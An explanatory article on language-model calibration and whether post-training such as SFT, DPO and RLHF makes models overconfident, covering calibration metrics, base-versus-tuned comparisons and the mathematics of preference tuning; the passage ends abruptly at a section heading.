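# Can the calibration that language models lose in RLHF be restored?

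## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days that get a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to a language model when each of its answers comes with a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is right. The model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers with confidence 0.7 are right, about 90% of those with confidence 0.9, and so on. If the answers are right less often than their confidence implies, the model is overconfident.

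Calibration can be judged only over many cases. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to meteorology and reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain fell on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast chance was between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low as a group, although none of them was wrong on its own.

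Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, which makes errors hard to spot. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. The model that reports low confidence when it is wrong is more useful, because users can then check those answers.

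Researchers have found that language models are often fairly well calibrated after their first stage of training, but that the later stages, which turn them into assistants, tend to make them overconfident. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Whether anyone can undo the damage depends on what kind of damage it is, which the usual calibration figure does not show.

### From logits to an answer probability

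A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. For options with logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of option k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the four letters A, B, C and D have logits of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, and ignore all other tokens. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.79, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits. Doubling every logit doubles the gaps and raises A's probability to 0.97, but the order of the options stays the same. Temperature scaling, the simplest of the proposed repairs, does the reverse by dividing all the logits by one fitted number.

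Multiple-choice questions make these probabilities easy to use. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give the model a question with lettered options and measure the probability that the next token is each letter. This is the answer probability, and the highest one is the model's confidence in its choice. The prompt has to include the options because otherwise the probability of a correct answer is split among its possible wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

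Even with letters, the measurement depends partly on how the question is posed, because the model may put much of its probability on other tokens. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reports this in Llama models that had been through only the first stage of training. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models put little total probability on the letters and so looked underconfident. Adding five examples moved the probability onto the letters, and confidence then matched accuracy well.

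Answer probability is one of several sources of confidence. A model can also state its confidence as a number in its reply (verbalized confidence), or researchers can sample several responses and count how many give the same answer (self-consistency). The measures described below apply to all of these sources, and a model may be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another.

### The stages of training

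The first stage is pretraining, in which the model is trained to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been trained specifically to follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect example instructions with good responses and train the model on those responses, still with log loss but on far less text.

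The next stage is preference tuning, which uses people's judgments of which of two responses to the same instruction is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A tuned model is one that has been through SFT, preference tuning or both.

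The important change for calibration comes with preference tuning. Log loss depends on the probability the language model gave to a piece of text, but a reward model scores only the response, so the score is the same whether the language model gave its answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

### Measuring calibration

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the answers it gives with confidence p have probability p of being correct. Researchers can't check this directly because few answers in a finite test have exactly the same confidence. Instead, they group answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points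 below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram alone does not show how many answers are in each bin.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Pavlovic (2025) works through a toy example in *Understanding Model Calibration*, with nine predictions and five bins of equal width. The top bin covers confidences above 0.8 and holds three predictions, with an average confidence of 0.87. Two of the three are right, so the accuracy is 0.67 and the gap is 0.20. The bin contributes 3/9 of that gap, or 0.067, to the ECE, which comes to 0.104 once the other bins are added.

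A model's ECE depends on the choice of bins. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked GPT-5.2 for its confidence on MMLU, a four-choice test, and computed the ECE of the same replies in several ways. The ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. Stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers, so a small shift in a bin's edge can move a large share of the answers into another bin.

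Papers differ in how they bin predictions to compute ECE. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal counts, as does *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), while *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen bins of equal width. In simulations based on image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins with equal counts give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width. Comparing ECE before and after a treatment within one paper is safer than comparing figures across papers.

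A worse problem is that confidence scores can be useless and still have a perfect ECE. In another of Pavlovic's examples, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a classifier that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same point about language models, so it reports two other measures alongside ECE.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that the score splits exactly into two parts, calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is the squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level. Refinement loss comes from right and wrong answers sharing the same confidence. Relabelling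 the confidence levels can remove all of the calibration loss, but it cannot separate answers that have the same confidence.

The other is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 1 when confidence separates the answers perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so rescaling them without changing their order doesn't affect it.

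### Why log loss favours honest probabilities

Take a kind of question to which the answer is A 70% of the time and B otherwise, and suppose the model has no means of telling the two cases apart. If it gives A the probability p, its average log loss is

−0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

When A is correct on 70% of questions, a model that gives A probability p has an average log loss of 0.61 at p = 0.7. The loss rises to 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99, because wrong answers are penalized more heavily as confidence grows. Underconfidence also raises the loss, to 0.69 at 0.5. The minimum is exactly at 0.7, where the model's confidence matches how often A is correct. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and the Brier score is another example. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because a model that always picks A gets 70% of these questions right whether its confidence is 0.51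 or 0.99.

The true frequencies are the best possible output under a proper loss, but a real model, with a limited form and imperfect training, may not end up near them. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which logistic regression minimizes log loss but is badly miscalibrated, even though always predicting 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated. The paper also proves that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its predictions would lower a strictly proper loss.

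This condition is much easier to meet than finding the best possible model. If the answers to which a model gives 0.7 are right only 60% of the time, changing every 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the loss. A large network can represent this correction with a few extra layers, so thorough training should already have found it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows a version of this with a one-line derivative. Suppose we multiply the probability of every response whose probability is above a certain threshold by a factor s, then renormalize. The slope of the loss at s = 1 is equal in size to a simple calibration gap at that threshold, so if there is a gap, some rescaling would reduce the loss. Because this check covers only one threshold, passing it is a weaker condition than having a low ECE.

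However, Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that image classifiers trained on log loss were clearly overconfident. Once their networks classified almost all the training images correctly, they could reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident, even as the loss on new images got worse. Błasiok and colleagues argue that current models mostly avoid this because their training sets are so large that the losses on training data and new data are nearly equal.

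For language models, the argument is still partly conjecture because nobody has proved that pretraining finds every easy correction, but the evidence favours it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) extended the theory from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers and tested it on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, as the theory predicts. The theory does not predict this for tuned models, whose training no longer minimizes log loss on ordinary text.

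### Two models with the same calibration error

Suppose two overconfident models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. The first gives a confidence of 0.95 to 500 answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.85 to the other 500, of which 50% are right. Its ECE is half of 0.05 plus half of 0.35, or 0.20. The second gives every answer a confidence of 0.90, and its ECE is also 0.20.

Recalibrating both models means replacing each confidence level with the model's accuracy at that level, measured on questions with known answers. For the first model, 0.95 becomes 0.90 and 0.85 becomes 0.50. For the second, 0.90 becomes 0.70.

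| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE before recalibration | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Brier score before | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| ECE after recalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score after | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, before and after | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Both repairs reduce ECE to zero, but the first model is more useful to someone who wants to act only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. It provides 500 such answers, 90% of them right, while the second provides none. Even before the repair, the first model's scores were higher for sound answers than for doubtful ones, although they were too high overall. The second model's scores contained no such distinction for a repair to recover.

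If tuning makes a model overconfident but its scores still separate likely correct answers from likely wrong ones, a simple correction to the scale of the scores is enough. If the scores no longer separate them, no correction to the scores can help, and the missing information has to come from elsewhere, perhaps the base model, repeated sampling or more training. Real models may well fall between these two cases, and a rise in expected calibration error (ECE) after tuning is compatible with either.

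For many current models, even the ECE is not public. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most evidence on how tuning affects calibration therefore comes from older reports and outside researchers.

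## How strong is the evidence that tuning damages calibration?

There is strong evidence that tuned models are usually more overconfident than their base models. Researchers have found this on multiple-choice and open questions, in several model families and with different measures of confidence. The evidence that RLHF in particular causes the increase is weaker, because most researchers treat tuning as a single step, and the few who separate its stages disagree about which one does the most harm.

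### The first results, in 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on MMLU, three smaller tests, and all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest model was well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and on LogiQA, a set of difficult logic problems.

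Larger models had lower ECE in almost every case, and adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered it further. Accuracy and ECE had no visible link across the BIG-bench tasks, so easy questions alone did not explain the good calibration.

The paper is mainly about base models, but it includes a quick experiment on models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Their calibration looked very poor on three tests, although a single temperature adjustment largely corrected it.

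A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the before-and-after comparison well known. It shows two reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU, one for the base model and one for the model after all its later training. OpenAI described the base model as highly calibrated and said the later training significantly hurt its calibration. The model probably didn't lose knowledge, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried.

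The second diagram shows the combined effect of everything that happened to GPT-4 after pretraining, so these diagrams can't isolate the effect of RLHF, although people often cite them as evidence about it. OpenAI confirmed that it used RLHF on the model but gave almost no other details of the training method.

The diagrams also use a different measure from most later work. OpenAI binned the probabilities of all four options on each question, while an ECE normally covers only the option the model chose. Suppose a model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.9 and splits the other 0.1 evenly, but is right only 70% of the time. The gap for the chosen option is 0.20. Each of the other options has a probability of 0.033 and is correct 10% of the time, a gap of 0.067. The average gap over all four options is 0.10, half the gap for the chosen option. Calibration errors measured this way therefore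 look smaller than those in later papers.

No major developer is known to have repeated the GPT-4 report's comparison of calibration before and after tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent reports and call the GPT-4 report a notable exception, though they add that their review is an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. Outsiders can't make the comparison for closed models because they have no access to the base versions. For example, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, measured a large calibration error (an ECE of 0.21) for OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA, a test of medical exam questions. Without the base model, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of that error came from tuning.

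### Later comparisons on open models

Most of the later evidence comes from models whose developers released both the base and the tuned version. Luo and colleagues drew reliability diagrams on MMLU for such pairs from four model families. The tuned models were consistently overconfident and less well calibrated than the base models.

They also calculated the ECE of many tuned models in each of MMLU's 57 subjects and averaged the results for each model. The average was 0.13 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, 0.16 for Yi-1.5-34B-Chat and Qwen3-8B, and 0.24 for Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. These averages probably overstate the error a little, because a typical subject has only about 250 questions. When so few questions are split into ten bins, chance alone produces some gaps between confidence and accuracy.

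The paper reports that on MedMCQA, the base models Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B had ECEs of 0.09, 0.07 and 0.04. The tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.22 on the same test, about three times that of the base Qwen2.5-7B. These two models also differ in size, but that should favour the tuned model, which is ten times larger, since Luo and colleagues found that the calibration error of tuned models falls with size.

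Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, because people usually ask chatbots questions without listing possible answers. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared tuned models with their base models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that models answer in their own words. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human judges on 99 of the 100 that the researchers checked. The tuned model was worse calibrated than its base model in all three families they tested. The tuned models' ECE was 0.17 for Llama 3.1, 0.34 for Qwen2.5 and 0.21 for Olmo2.

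Larger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Among the tuned Qwen2.5 models, the ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.34 at 7 billion parameters to 0.21 at 72 billion.

The absolute size of these errors depends partly on how Tan and colleagues defined confidence, which was the average probability of all the tokens in the reply. Many of those tokens are easy to predict whatever the answer is. If a reply has four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50, its confidence is 0.87, even though the last token may be the only one that matters. A model could therefore look more confident just by using more words. The prompt asked for brief answers, which should limit this effect, but it may still account for some of the difference between base and tuned models.

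Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using self-consistency. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence in that group's answer. Under this measure, a model becomes more confident only if its responses agree more often in meaning, not if it settles on one way of phrasing an answer.

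In one study, researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on base and tuned models, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on short answers, but many of the tuned models were not, and these were typically overconfident. This is the most persuasive evidence on open models, because neither the multiple-choice format nor the wording of replies can explain the overconfidence.

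The papers disagree about whether size affects the calibration of base models. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated, while Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation, and even their models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. The lettered answer format may explain part of the disagreement. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of base models built for research. When the models predicted the next token of ordinary text, ECE was below 0.1 at every size and changed little. On MMLU's lettered questions, where none of the models did much better than guessing, ECE fell steadily as size increased. The larger models were not much more accurate, but their confidence was lower and so closer to their accuracy.

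### Is RLHF to blame?

Researchers need a copy of the model from the end of each training stage to find out which stage damages calibration. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released such copies for Olmo2 and for Tülu 3, Ai2's tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Both models went through SFT, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Neither model went through RLHF.

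Tan and colleagues tested the Olmo2 models on TriviaQA, and Luo and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 models on MedMCQA. The table gives the ECE after each stage.

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Tülu 3 8B, MedMCQA | 0.149 | 0.251 | 0.252 |

Calibration got worse at every stage, but the stage with the largest increase in ECE differed between models. In Olmo2, DPO and RLVR together raised ECE by 0.049. SFT probably raised it by more than that. It would have done so unless the base model's ECE was already above 0.11, which seems unlikely because Tan and colleagues describe the base models as well calibrated.

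In Tülu 3, DPO added 0.10 to the calibration error and RLVR added almost nothing. The Brier score also rose with DPO, from 0.237 to 0.282, and then stayed there. Luo and colleagues give no figure for the Llama 3.1 base model, but the error of 0.09 for its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, suggests that SFT added about 0.05, half as much as DPO. The two sets of results use different tests and define confidence differently, so it is hard to say whether the models really differ.

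Other evidence is mixed on whether SFT alone damages calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. But *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that in Tülu 3 one type of confident error rose from 63 cases to 258 after SFT alone, and rose further after DPO and RLVR. This count also depends on how many questions the model gets wrong, so it is not a measure of calibration, but the increase is too large to treat SFT as harmless.

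Zhu and colleagues make the clearest case that SFT, rather than RLHF, damages calibration. They trained the base model LLaMA-7B on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and example responses generated by a GPT model, or OpenAssistant, a similar set written by volunteers. They then measured ECE on next-token prediction, factual statements from Wikipedia and MMLU.

SFT generally made calibration worse on all three tasks, and more training usually made it worse. Training on Alpaca did more harm than training on OpenAssistant. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, but its calibration deteriorated quickly on later passes. The damage was much smaller when the researchers used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones.

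Zhu and colleagues next applied RLHF to the Alpaca model and found no significant further loss of calibration, even after three passes. They concluded that RLHF might not further harm calibration in models already trained with SFT.

This may not hold for commercial models. The researchers used LoRA for the RLHF stage, and their SFT results show that LoRA limits damage to calibration. They also started from the model that SFT had harmed most, so there was less calibration left to lose. Finally, GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the responses used to train the reward model. The experiment shows that light RLHF can leave calibration roughly unchanged, but a developer's full training run could have a different effect.

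The direct evidence that RLHF damages calibration is not much better. It consists mainly of a quick experiment by Kadavath and colleagues and the GPT-4 diagrams, which do not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of OpenAI's training. The evidence against DPO is stronger, because the Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Mistral comparisons all measure calibration immediately before and after DPO.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that tuning can damage calibration even without human preferences. In *Know When You're Wrong*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in three separate ways: SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two methods made calibration worse. For the classification tasks, the preferred response in each DPO pair was the correct label and the rejected one was a random wrong label, so the pairs did not reflect anyone's taste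 for confident answers. However, the model had already been tuned before the experiment, so the results do not show what each method would do to a base model.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares SFT with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several sampled answers to the same question against each other. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident. SFT gave much better calibration, even on questions unlike those in training.

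SFT does well in these two papers and badly in the work of Zhu and colleagues, probably because the training data differed. In *Know When You're Wrong*, SFT used the right answers to the same kinds of question that appeared in the test, so log loss acted directly on the probabilities that the researchers later measured. Alpaca and OpenAssistant contain general instructions and replies, and training on them doesn't force the model's probabilities on exam questions or Wikipedia facts to stay accurate. Developers mostly use this second kind of SFT to turn a base model into an assistant.

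Serious overconfidence is common after tuning but not inevitable, and the damage also varies between developers. On MMLU, Tan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.11 for Meta's own tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.25 for Olmo2-7B-Instruct. Luo and colleagues found 0.20 for Tülu 3, which has the same base model as Meta's version. The Tülu 3 figure is an average over subjects, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that two ways of tuning the same base model can have quite different effects.

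### Where base models are poorly calibrated

Base models' reputation for good calibration also comes from tests under fairly favourable conditions. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it 20 worked examples did not help. To use this option correctly, a model has to judge that every other answer is wrong, which is harder than deciding which of them looks best.

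When the researchers showed the largest model one answer from a multiple-choice test and asked whether it was true or false, the model was well calibrated except at extreme probabilities, where it was overconfident. When they asked it to judge answers it had written itself, without giving it worked examples, its probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%.

Worked examples also matter for ordinary questions, as the underconfident Llama models of He and colleagues showed. Kadavath and colleagues got better results than He and colleagues without examples, but adding some still helped. Examples also affect comparisons between base and tuned models, since a base model may do badly without them simply because it does not recognise the format. Tuning can fix that while making the model overconfident in other ways. Tan and colleagues and Nakkiran and colleagues made their comparisons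 fairer by putting five examples in every prompt for both base and tuned models.

The most important exception is step-by-step reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they had to answer at once, but became underconfident when asked to work through the problems first. If 30 of 50 responses to a problem give the same answer, the model's confidence in that answer is 0.6. On a set of grade-school problems, however, the most common answer was almost always right.

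Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on their theory of why pretraining produces calibration. According to this theory, a model can correct its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with that answer. It can often do this for a simple factual question, but not for a problem that takes many steps. In a test on Qwen2.5 base models, the ones that more easily learned to predict the spread of their own answers were also better calibrated.

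Tuned models that reasoned step by step were also inconsistent: they were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on a harder set based largely on competition mathematics. The claim that base models are calibrated and tuning makes them overconfident therefore holds best for short answers to factual and multiple-choice questions. On problems that need long reasoning, matching the base model's confidence would not be enough to calibrate a tuned model.

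## Why does preference tuning make models overconfident?

The reward in preference tuning does not depend on the probability of a response, so a model can raise its average reward by moving probability from its second-best answer to its best one, even if it has learned nothing new about which is right. A formula for the ideal result of this training shows which way the probabilities move, and that a single temperature can reverse only some of these changes.

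### The ideal result of preference tuning

Take a prompt x and a response y. The reward model gives the response a score, r(x, y). The reference model is the model as it was before preference tuning, usually after SFT, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability it gives to the response. RLHF trains a new distribution, π(y|x), to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from π. The second penalizes moving away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference.

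*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this for one prompt by treating each response's probability as a separate variable, with a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep their sum at 1. At the maximum, the derivative for every response is zero:

r(x, y) − β [ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + 1] + λ = 0

Rearranging makes ln π(y|x) equal to ln π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β plus a constant, so the best distribution is

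π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a shorter proof. For any other π, the objective is exactly β KL(π ‖ π*) below its maximum, so only π* reaches it.

The formula is easier to read as a comparison of two responses, a and b, because Z(x) cancels:

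ln(π*(a|x) / π*(b|x)) = ln(π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)) + (r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β

Tuning adds the reward gap between two answers, divided by β, to the reference model's log odds. Suppose the reference model gives answers a and b probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward for a is higher by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The log odds of a rise by 2, which raises its probability to 0.92. If answers like a are right 60% of the time, the model is now overconfident by 32 percentage points.

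The formula applies to DPO as well as RLHF. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO and PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, follow the gradient of this objective, while DPO fits the model to π* directly. Real training may stop well short of π*, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

Some recent methods leave out the KL penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the model that best meets the training objective then always gives the response with the highest reward, even if another response scores almost as well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

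If the reference model is calibrated and all the competing answers earn the same reward, the formula does not change their relative probabilities. When the rewards differ, the effect on calibration depends on which answers earn more.

### When a temperature can undo the change

Suppose the reward favours whatever the reference model already finds likely, so that r(x, y) = c · ln π_ref(y|x) + constant, with c above zero. Then exp(r/β) is proportional to π_ref raised to the power c/β, and the formula becomes

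π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + c/β)

This only sharpens the distribution, making likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely without changing their order. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes, so setting T = 1 + c/β reverses the sharpening exactly.

If c equals β, the power is 2. When the reference model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, the tuned model gives them 0.85, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01. The top answer is no more likely to be right than before. Setting T to 2 restores the original probabilities.

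The reversal is exact only for single-token answers, such as an option letter. In a longer response, the reward sharpens the probability of the whole response, while a temperature acts on each token separately, and the two generally give different distributions.

Human raters do seem to reward likely text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, with each pair matched on prompt and correctness score. Raters still tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the response with the higher probability under a base model. The estimated weight on log probability was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These weights can't be substituted directly for c in the formula, because the researchers averaged log probability over the tokens of each response, while the formula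 uses the total.

In their model, the reward also includes the true quality of the response, so preference tuning produces pure sharpening only among responses of equal quality. Many jokes about coffee may be equally good, unlike a right and a wrong answer to a factual question. However, raters who cannot tell which answer is right may consider the two equally good, and could then favor the more familiar one. If so, this kind of sharpening would be strongest on questions the raters find hard.

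Typicality bias may help explain why the evidence against DPO is more consistent than the evidence against SFT. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT has no built-in tendency to make responses less varied. Responses can end up too varied or not varied enough, depending on the model and the data. A reward learned from preference data, by contrast, can preserve the raters' taste for conventional responses even when it is estimated perfectly.

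Matrenok and colleagues use "sharpening" more broadly, for any training that concentrates probability on solutions the model could already find easily. They cite evidence that this accounts for most of what reinforcement learning does to models trained on problems with checkable answers. Success on a single attempt improves, but the gain often shrinks or reverses when the model gets many attempts at each problem. They suggest this happens because raising the success rate from 0.9 to 1 on an easy problem adds as much average reward as raising it from 0 to 0.1 on a hard one, and is usually much easier for the model. This broader kind of sharpening need not raise every probability to the same power, so a single temperature may not reverse it.

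*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) tried something close to the pure form on models with 3 billion parameters. The reward was the base model's log probability, with no KL penalty, so a model would maximize it by always giving the base model's most likely response. Training was highly unstable. Developers normally train on judgments of quality or correctness instead, which can change probabilities in more complicated ways.

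### When no temperature can undo it

Suppose the reward includes a fixed bonus for option A on every question. If the bonus divided by β is ln 4, tuning multiplies the odds of A by four. The table compares this bonus with sharpening by a power of 2 on three two-option questions. Each entry is the probability of A.

| Reference model | After sharpening | Sharpening, then T = 2 | After bonus for A | Bonus, then T = 2 |
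|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the first question, both kinds of tuning raise the probability of A to 0.94, and a temperature of 2 corrects both. On the second, the bonus makes A more likely than B, although B was more likely under the reference model. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes their order, so no temperature can make B more likely again. On the third, the bonus leaves the two options equally likely, and they stay at 0.50 at every temperature.

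Anyone who knew the size of the bonus could subtract it from A's logit and recover all three original probabilities. A reward for style is harder to correct, because the bonus depends on how each answer is worded and so varies from question to question.

Reward models do have preferences like these. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for them by changing one feature of a response at a time, such as by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. Its results suggest that standard RLHF magnifies small quirks in the preference data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models used as judges prefer longer answers and favour responses in one position in the prompt, regardless of content. These findings concern the position of whole responses, so they are not evidence of a bonus for the letter A.

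### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues identified another source of overconfidence, which remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Reward models usually assume that the share of people who prefer response a to response b is

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If 70% of people prefer response a to response b, the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose the reference model gives the two responses equal probability. With β = 1, the tuned model's probability of a is 0.70, which matches the human split. With β = 0.1, the log-odds of a over b rise to 8.5, and the probability of a exceeds 0.999.

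The reference model's own probabilities add to the effect. If they already favour a by 70 to 30, the tuned model assigns a probability of 0.84 to a even with β = 1, because the formula in effect counts the same preference twice. In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the tuned model gives no weight to the minority preference.

Divided preferences are common, even among people trained to compare responses. The paper cites disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier projects. As a remedy, it proposes replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability over more responses. On Llama-2-7B, a variant of this method reduced the divergence between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

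Matching human preferences would still not guarantee calibration. If 70% of raters prefer an answer, its chance of being right could be much higher or lower than 70%. Raters may share a misconception, or they may agree on the right answer but prefer different phrasings.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) link preference collapse to calibration in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that a model trained to favour one response too strongly in each training pair also does so in pairs it has not seen, and then among multiple-choice options. It puts nearly all its probability on one of A, B, C and D, whether or not that option is right.

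The researchers measured ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20 for four tuned models on a mixture of three multiple-choice tests. They chose these models partly for their poor calibration and left out Meta's own tuned Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent, so the range is not typical of tuned models.

Their results fit the explanation, but overconfidence on multiple-choice questions could also come from SFT or from a reward for correctness, and the experiments do not separate these causes. The choice of option also depends at least partly on correctness, since three of the four models answered more than 60% of the questions correctly.

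### Separating the answer from its format

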